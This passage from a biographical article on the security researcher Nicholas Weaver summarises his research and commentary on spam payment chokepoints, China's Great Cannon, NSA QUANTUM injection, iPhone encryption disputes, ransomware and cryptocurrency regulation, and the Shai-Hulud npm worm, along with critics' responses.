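By 2010 Weaver was also studying attackers who were trying to sell things. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which part of the spam business would be hardest for spammers to replace. Weaver is twelfth of the paper's fifteen authors, most of whom were from UC San Diego.

From August to October 2010 the team collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. Its software visited the domains that accounted for 98% of them. The team then grouped the sites selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and traced them to 45 sales programs, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

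The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card. Their arrangement with the card issuer let them see which bank collected the money for the seller. Of these attempts, 76 were authorised and 56 went through completely, and most of the goods arrived. The 76 authorised purchases involved only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

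Other parts of the business also looked concentrated, with a single Russian company having registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and hosting was cheap and plentiful, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers could not find a provider willing to open one in under five days. They kept buying for another four months, during which many programs changed banks but only one new bank joined the list. Levchenko and his co-authors proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the listed banks, an idea close to the one Weaver later applied to ransomware.

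The 95% is a share of spam volume because the team did not know how much each program sold. The team also assumed that every site in a program used the same bank, and its test purchases turned up only two exceptions. The study left out pornography and gambling, and for legal reasons the researchers bought only non-prescription medicines. They showed where spammers were vulnerable but did not test whether cutting off payments would stop them.

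### The Great Cannon

In March 2015 somebody tried to knock GreatFire.org offline. The organisation helps people get around Chinese censorship. The attack first hit the servers it rented from Amazon, then its pages on the code-hosting site GitHub. The traffic came from the browsers of people, mostly outside mainland China, who did not know they were taking part. *An Analysis of China's "Great Cannon"* (2015), by Marczak, Weaver and eight colleagues, followed Citizen Lab's preliminary report, *China's Great Cannon* (2015).

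The attack used packet injection, in which an attacker sends forged traffic that a victim's computer accepts as coming from the site it contacted. Many websites load advertising or visitor-counting scripts from the Chinese search company Baidu. When a browser outside China requested one, a device at China's network border sometimes replied instead with a malicious script that made the browser flood GreatFire's services with requests.

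Earlier reports had blamed the Great Firewall, China's censorship system, which also forges packets. The team tested this by sending its own requests to a Baidu server. The Firewall inspects a copy of the traffic, so it can add packets but can't remove any, and the server's real reply still arrives after the forged one. When the forged reply contained the malicious script, no real reply arrived. When the researchers sent the same request again, the server answered as if the request were new. Something had removed the original request before it reached the server, so this was a separate system, which the team named the Great Cannon.

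Every packet carries a limit on how many routers it can pass through before one discards it. The researchers located the Cannon by raising this limit one step at a time until forged replies appeared. The Cannon was on the same link as the Firewall in the networks of two Chinese providers. It acted on only 526 of 30,000 requests (1.75%) from three test addresses and ignored all requests from a fourth.

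Marczak and his co-authors attributed the Cannon to the Chinese government. The evidence is circumstantial but strong, since the Cannon was beside the Firewall on two providers' networks, where few others could have put equipment. Both systems also produced the same odd pattern in their packet counters, and the team knew of no public software that did so. The choice of target points to the government as well. A Chinese news article called the preliminary report false.

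The effect of the attack is less clear. The attack disrupted GitHub, and GreatFire said it was very costly. But when the researchers checked traffic between the Berkeley laboratory and the Amazon servers involved, more than 99% of connection attempts still got an answer.

The team also searched eight months of the laboratory's traffic for the Cannon's fingerprint and found only the GreatFire attack. An anonymous colleague then searched two years of other logs and found several earlier attacks, the first a year before GreatFire.

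With a small change, the Cannon's operators could have aimed it at a single person and sent malware instead of the script. Marczak and colleagues had not observed such an attack. A forged reply to one person would probably appear only in recordings of that person's traffic, so a search of other people's networks could easily miss it.

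## Public commentary on surveillance, cryptocurrency and software security

On 13 November 2013, sixteen months before the Great Cannon attack, Wired published Weaver's essay *Our Government Has Weaponized the Internet. Here's How They Did It*. It explained QUANTUM, the packet injection system of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which documents leaked by Edward Snowden had exposed. Weaver already knew the technique, having written a packet injector from scratch in a few hours about five years earlier. When he later gave an online talk for Georgia Tech, his host recalled Weaver's story of opening the Guardian and finding that the NSA had in effect confirmed his research.

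### QUANTUM and universal encryption

The NSA's wiretaps read traffic on the Internet's main links. Like the Great Firewall, they can only add packets, so a forged reply has to arrive before the real one. In the QUANTUMINSERT attack, the wiretap waits for a request that identifies the target, such as a visit to LinkedIn, then sends a forged reply that redirects the browser to one of the agency's FOXACID servers. The server looks for a flaw in the browser and takes over the computer. Weaver wrote that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had used this attack to break into the Belgian phone company Belgacom.

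QUANTUMCOOKIE identifies people who use the anonymity network Tor. When a user's browser requests something trivial, such as a small image, a forged reply redirects it to a site like Hotmail. The browser then sends its Hotmail cookies, the small files that identify a user to the site, and a wiretap captures them.

Weaver then listed attacks that he had no evidence for but thought obvious to any expert. For example, an attacker could insert spyware into software downloads. A small country could buy advertisements hosted on its own servers, so that foreign targets' traffic would pass its wiretaps.

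Weaver concluded, "The only self defense from all of the above is universal encryption." These attacks depend on reading a request and on the victim accepting a reply from the wrong sender, and properly authenticated encryption prevents both. He granted that encrypting everything would be difficult and expensive. Encryption also does not stop one attack on his list, in which an attacker holding a certificate that the victim's browser accepts can pose as the real site and decrypt the traffic.

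Fox-IT's *Deep dive into QUANTUM INSERT* (2015) showed that network monitors, including Bro, can detect the attack. This is a weaker objection to the word "only" than it might seem, because an alarm doesn't stop a forged reply that has already reached the browser.

Weaver also expected other countries to copy the NSA. In the conclusion of his second Wired essay, *A Close Look at the NSA's Most Powerful Internet Attack Tool* (2014), published on 13 March, he wrote that a $50 Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, could carry out the same kind of attack on the Wi-Fi of a Starbucks in Washington. Schneier (2014) quoted the passage in *Nicholas Weaver Explains how QUANTUM Works*. That August, Schneier (2014) reported in *QUANTUM Technology Sold by Cyberweapons Arms Manufacturers* that companies were selling such tools. The Great Cannon followed in March 2015, and a month later *The Further Democratization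 of QUANTUM* (Schneier, 2015) repeated Weaver's call for universal encryption.

The forecast proved correct, but it was fairly safe. China had been injecting packets for censorship for years, and Weaver had already mentioned in his first essay FinFly, a commercial product that put spyware into downloads.

He objected to how the NSA kept adding targets and functions to QUANTUM, not to all surveillance. He wrote in the second essay that hardly anyone would have minded if the agency had used it only on would-be terrorists. In 2016 he spoke on bulk surveillance at the Enigma security conference, and by then he had also written for Lawfare.

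### iPhones and the FBI

His earliest known Lawfare post is *iPhones, the FBI, and Going Dark*, a guest post that Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, introduced on 4 August 2015. "Going dark" is the FBI's phrase for losing access to evidence, largely because of encryption. Weaver thought the FBI was wrong to call locked iPhones "bricks" that held nothing useful for investigators, and that Apple was wrong to call iMessage "end-to-end" secure, meaning that only the sender's and recipient's devices could read a message.

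Weaver argued that investigators can get plenty of information from an iPhone. The phone company can supply a record of where the phone has been. Many owners use a four-digit passcode, which police can crack by trying every combination, or a fingerprint, which police can compel them to provide. By default, the phone also backs up photographs and undeleted messages to Apple, which must hand them over if served with a warrant.

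iMessage's weakness was the server that distributes encryption keys. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone asks Apple for Bob's public keys, one for each of his devices, and encrypts the message for all of them. If Apple added an FBI key to that list, Alice's phone would encrypt the message for the FBI too, and she had no way to check the list. This is a serious limit on the advice he gave in 2013. Encryption keeps out a wiretap, but users still have to trust whoever hands out the keys.

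Weaver sympathized somewhat with the FBI, writing that if he were its director, he would be angry that Apple had built a system capable of wiretapping and then refused to use it. He wanted Apple either to enable the back door or to close it publicly.

He took a harder line in *Not a Slippery Slope, but a Jump off the Cliff* (17 February 2016). A court had ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the protections on an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, so that the FBI could get into it. At first Weaver found this reasonable because the FBI already had the phone and the software, if leaked, would endanger only people with older phones and weak passcodes.

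He changed his mind because of the precedent. If a court could make Apple sign malicious software for a phone in an evidence room, he argued, it could by the same logic make Apple, Microsoft or Google send such software to a suspect's device as a routine update. He expected the NSA to ask a secret court for the same power, and France and Israel to demand it for devices on their territory. People would then have reason to distrust automatic updates, which he called perhaps the greatest innovation in computer security in fifteen years.

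This prediction is about judges as much as computers, and a judge could distinguish between a seized phone and one still in its owner's pocket. No court settled the matter. The FBI's general counsel at the time later defended the bureau's effort in an article for the think tank R Street, recalling that the dispute ended abruptly when the FBI found another way into the phone. The FBI has since recommended encrypted messaging apps itself, but on a Lawfare podcast about that advice, Susan Landau of Tufts University interpreted the phrase "responsibly managed encryption" as code for avoiding end-to-end encryption.

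### Ransomware as a Bitcoin problem

Weaver made his best-known argument about cryptocurrency in *The Ransomware Problem Is a Bitcoin Problem*, published in Lawfare on 27 May 2021. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had shut down on 7 May after an attack and paid a ransom of nearly $5 million. Weaver argues that the usual remedies are limited because nobody can patch a flaw that only the attackers know about, and Russia neither prosecutes nor extradites gangs that attack foreigners. He concludes that the remaining option is to target the money, since criminals who can't collect payment can't stay in business.

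His main evidence was what happened after *Click Trajectories* traced most spam-advertised goods to three banks. According to Weaver, those banks closed the spammers' accounts within days of a New York Times story about the research. Pfizer then went after anyone selling under the Viagra name, using test purchases to identify each seller's bank and complaining to it. Weaver wrote that the Viagra spam business was effectively dead in less than a year. He was describing his own group's success, and his direct evidence was angry remarks by spammers, one of whom said that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

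He then ruled out the ways to move $5 million, one at a time:

- **Bank transfer.** Even a corrupt bank would refuse, because it could lose its access to the world financial system.
- **Cash.** The ransom would weigh 50 kilograms in $100 bills, and somebody would have to carry it abroad.
- **Cryptocurrency.** By elimination, this is the only channel left, so governments that disrupt it should be able to disrupt ransomware.

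J.P. Koning, who writes about payment systems, accepted most of this. In an article for AIER, an economic research institute, he agreed that large ransoms depend on cryptocurrency but noted that small ones never had, since earlier gangs collected them through Western Union, prepaid cards and iTunes gift cards. On his blog, Moneyness, he was also less absolute about banks. A gang might get one large transfer through under a false identity, but would then have to abandon the account, whereas it can use Bitcoin for several attacks a day. Koning's version is easier to defend than Weaver's because it requires only that the alternatives be impractical on a large scale.

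Koning also identified a weakness in the comparison with spam. Western Union and the prepaid card company Green Dot tightened their rules when governments pressed them. Bitcoin has no company in charge to do the same, so governments can put pressure only on the businesses around it.

Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, objected that a victim could disguise the ransom by hiring a local "data recovery" firm, which would pay a foreign specialist, who would pay the gang's front company. Each would appear to be paying an ordinary invoice. Weaver's answer about banks works only if the bank can recognize a ransom payment.

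The critics preferred to stop victims from paying ransoms. Koning, responding to another writer's call for a ban on cryptocurrency, thought a ban was overkill. He suggested that the US Treasury give perhaps nine months' notice and then put every ransomware gang on its sanctions list, which would make it illegal for Americans to pay them. The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard considered a ban "exceedingly unlikely" and expected penalties for paying sanctioned groups instead.

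### Miners and exchanges

In *How to Start Disrupting Cryptocurrencies* (9 June 2021), Weaver proposed miners as a first target. Bitcoin's miners collect pending transactions into blocks and compete to add the next block to the public ledger. Weaver compared them to village stone carvers who race to record everybody's cheques on a tablet, with a fee for the winner. He argued that regulators would call the winning carver a money transmitter, and American law requires money transmitters to check who their customers are. He wanted FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, to call miners money transmitters too.

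Bitcoin's supporters reply that no one participant is responsible because the system is decentralised. But one identifiable miner chooses the transactions in each block, and Weaver reported that seven mining pools, groups that share the work and the reward, validated 75% of all transactions. A small pool called Marathon spent May 2021 screening transactions for signs of crime, but stopped because other Bitcoin users objected. Gerard, quoted on DSHR's Blog, thought this showed that miners could have complied all along.

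The legal question is whether a miner "accepts" money, since miners record transfers but never hold the coins. According to *Regulating Cryptocurrency Non Custodial Service Providers Through Bank Secrecy Act*, the Act can't impose its duties on businesses that don't take custody of the assets they help move. That article is about wallets, mixers and decentralised exchanges, but its reasoning seems to apply to miners too. Weaver conceded that the law was complicated but thought new guidance from FinCEN would be enough. Senators later drafted a bill to bring miners under the Act, and an open letter from the industry, Blockworks' *Dear senators, don't drive crypto miners, validators and more out*, called it "a gross overreach of power".

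There is also a practical problem, because a ransom payment needs only one willing miner. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so if pools with 90% of the mining power refused a payment, one of the others would still confirm it in about 100 minutes on average. Weaver hoped to shrink mining enough that somebody could afford to rewrite the ledger, though he did not expect to stop it entirely. He was certain that victims would pay $1 million to undo a $5 million ransom.

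Eight days later, he and Schneier published a broader plan in Slate, *How to Cut Down on Ransomware Attacks Without Banning Bitcoin* (2021). They called a ban impossible because too many legitimate interests used cryptocurrency, mostly for speculation. They proposed instead to make cryptocurrency less useful to criminals, who can't buy much with Bitcoin and have to convert it into ordinary money.

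A gang first sends its Bitcoin to a poorly regulated exchange and swaps it for another cryptocurrency. It then moves the new currency to a second exchange and buys Bitcoin again, which breaks the trail. Finally, it sells the clean Bitcoin on an exchange with access to banks. Sums this large stand out unless many ordinary trades surround them, so the gangs would be easier to detect in a smaller market.

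Schneier and Weaver suggested several ways to shrink the market and monitor what remained. They wanted exchanges to report every large net seller, because speculators buy about as much as they sell, while victims only buy and gangs only sell. The Treasury would cut off any exchange that refused, along with its bank. They also proposed stricter tax enforcement to make speculation less attractive, and wanted to shut down Tether, a cryptocurrency supposedly backed by dollars, because the exchanges that gangs use for swapping depend on it.

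When Schneier reposted the essay as *Disrupting Ransomware by Disrupting Bitcoin*, one reader objected that somebody who bought Bitcoin years ago and sells it now is also a net seller. This is a fair point, although the plan only called for reporting such people, and an honest investor could explain the sale. The same reader warned that driving off criminals would leave the security holes open for foreign militaries.

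DSHR's Blog was favorable to the plan but described its focus on Bitcoin as already out of date. The gang that attacked Colonial had preferred Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides its transactions, and charged 10% extra for payment in Bitcoin. The surcharge made sense, since American investigators traced and seized about 85% of the bitcoins Colonial paid. By July 2021 another gang, REvil, was demanding only Monero. But this did not become general practice, and *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, still found ransomware dominated by Bitcoin.

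### Ransomware in 2026

The US government took some of the steps that Schneier and Weaver wanted. The Treasury sanctioned the exchange SUEX in September 2021, according to Financier Worldwide's *Silicon Valley meets Washington*, and in early 2023 FinCEN moved to cut the Russian exchange Bitzlato off from American banks. Chainalysis still put illicit cryptocurrency laundering of all kinds at more than $82 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

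Ransomware payments have levelled off. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024, and expected later discoveries to raise the 2025 total to around $900 million. Claimed attacks grew by 50% while the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, the lowest yet, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the median payment rose to nearly $60,000, more than four times the 2024 figure.

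The trend continued into the autumn of 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the firm's cases from July to September ended without payment. The median payment among its clients was $400,000. Many gangs now skip encryption and only threaten to publish stolen data. Victims who can keep working have little reason to buy a promise of deletion they can't verify. Leaked chats from one gang have since exposed several companies that paid for secrecy.

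So payments stopped growing mainly because victims refused to pay, while the channel Weaver wanted to close stayed open. This is closer to Koning's aim, although much of it happened without the general embargo he proposed. It doesn't refute Weaver's claim that large ransoms need cryptocurrency, and the rise in attacks shows how far governments are from the eradication he hoped for. International action has also lost some momentum. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of 76 countries and organisations, met in Singapore on 16 October 2026 and for the first time published no joint statement (Pérez-Alonso, 2026, *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*).

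### Shai-Hulud and human approval

Weaver also comments on software security for Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's news site. The site tagged him in at least ten stories between October 2022 and September 2025, including stories on stolen password vaults and a breach at T-Mobile. None is mainly about AI, and the line in his SC World biography about preferring explainable problems ("no AI") is weak evidence of a view on AI.

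Weaver returned to the subject of worms in the latest of the ten, Krebs on Security's *Self-Replicating Worm Hits 180+ Software Packages* (2025). The worm, Shai-Hulud, spread through npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript code. It appeared on 14 September 2025 and within two days had infected at least 187 packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike.

When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, stored codes that let software log in without a person. It published any it found to GitHub. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could update and released new versions of them. Anyone who installed one of those versions could pass the worm on.

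Weaver called the worm "a supply chain attack that conducts a supply chain attack", meaning that it reached victims through software they trusted and then used them to poison more software. It found its next targets on the victim's machine rather than by scanning, which is one of the five ways of finding targets listed in his 2003 taxonomy.

Weaver wanted npm and every similar package repository to require a person to explicitly approve each release using phishing-proof two-factor authentication. A stolen token alone would then not be enough to publish a release. He told Krebs that with anything less, such attacks would "continue and become far more common".

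Requiring a person to approve every release would interrupt the many projects that build and release software automatically. Approval also fails if the person doesn't notice that somebody has tampered with the code. But a worm has to repeat its attack at every step, so waiting for approval each time would slow it greatly, even if some people said yes.

The attacks continued in August 2026, when a variant called ChainDrop got in through compromised GitHub accounts. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 400 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a total three times as high on the same day. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that an older Shai-Hulud payload returned in September after 111 days. Cleanup is hard because some victims use their own infected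 packages internally and can reinfect themselves when they restore their systems, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026).

An October case is the most relevant to Weaver's demand. Cross (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that a worm in the package Tensorlake generated valid provenance attestations, the signed records meant to show where a package came from. If the report is right, an automatic check of those records would have accepted the worm's releases.

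That month, Trent (2026) wrote in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that these worms had gone from novel to ordinary within the year and still searched for npm tokens that could publish without a second proof of identity. Weaver was right that the attacks would continue. His claim that human approval would slow them remains untested while npm accepts such tokens.
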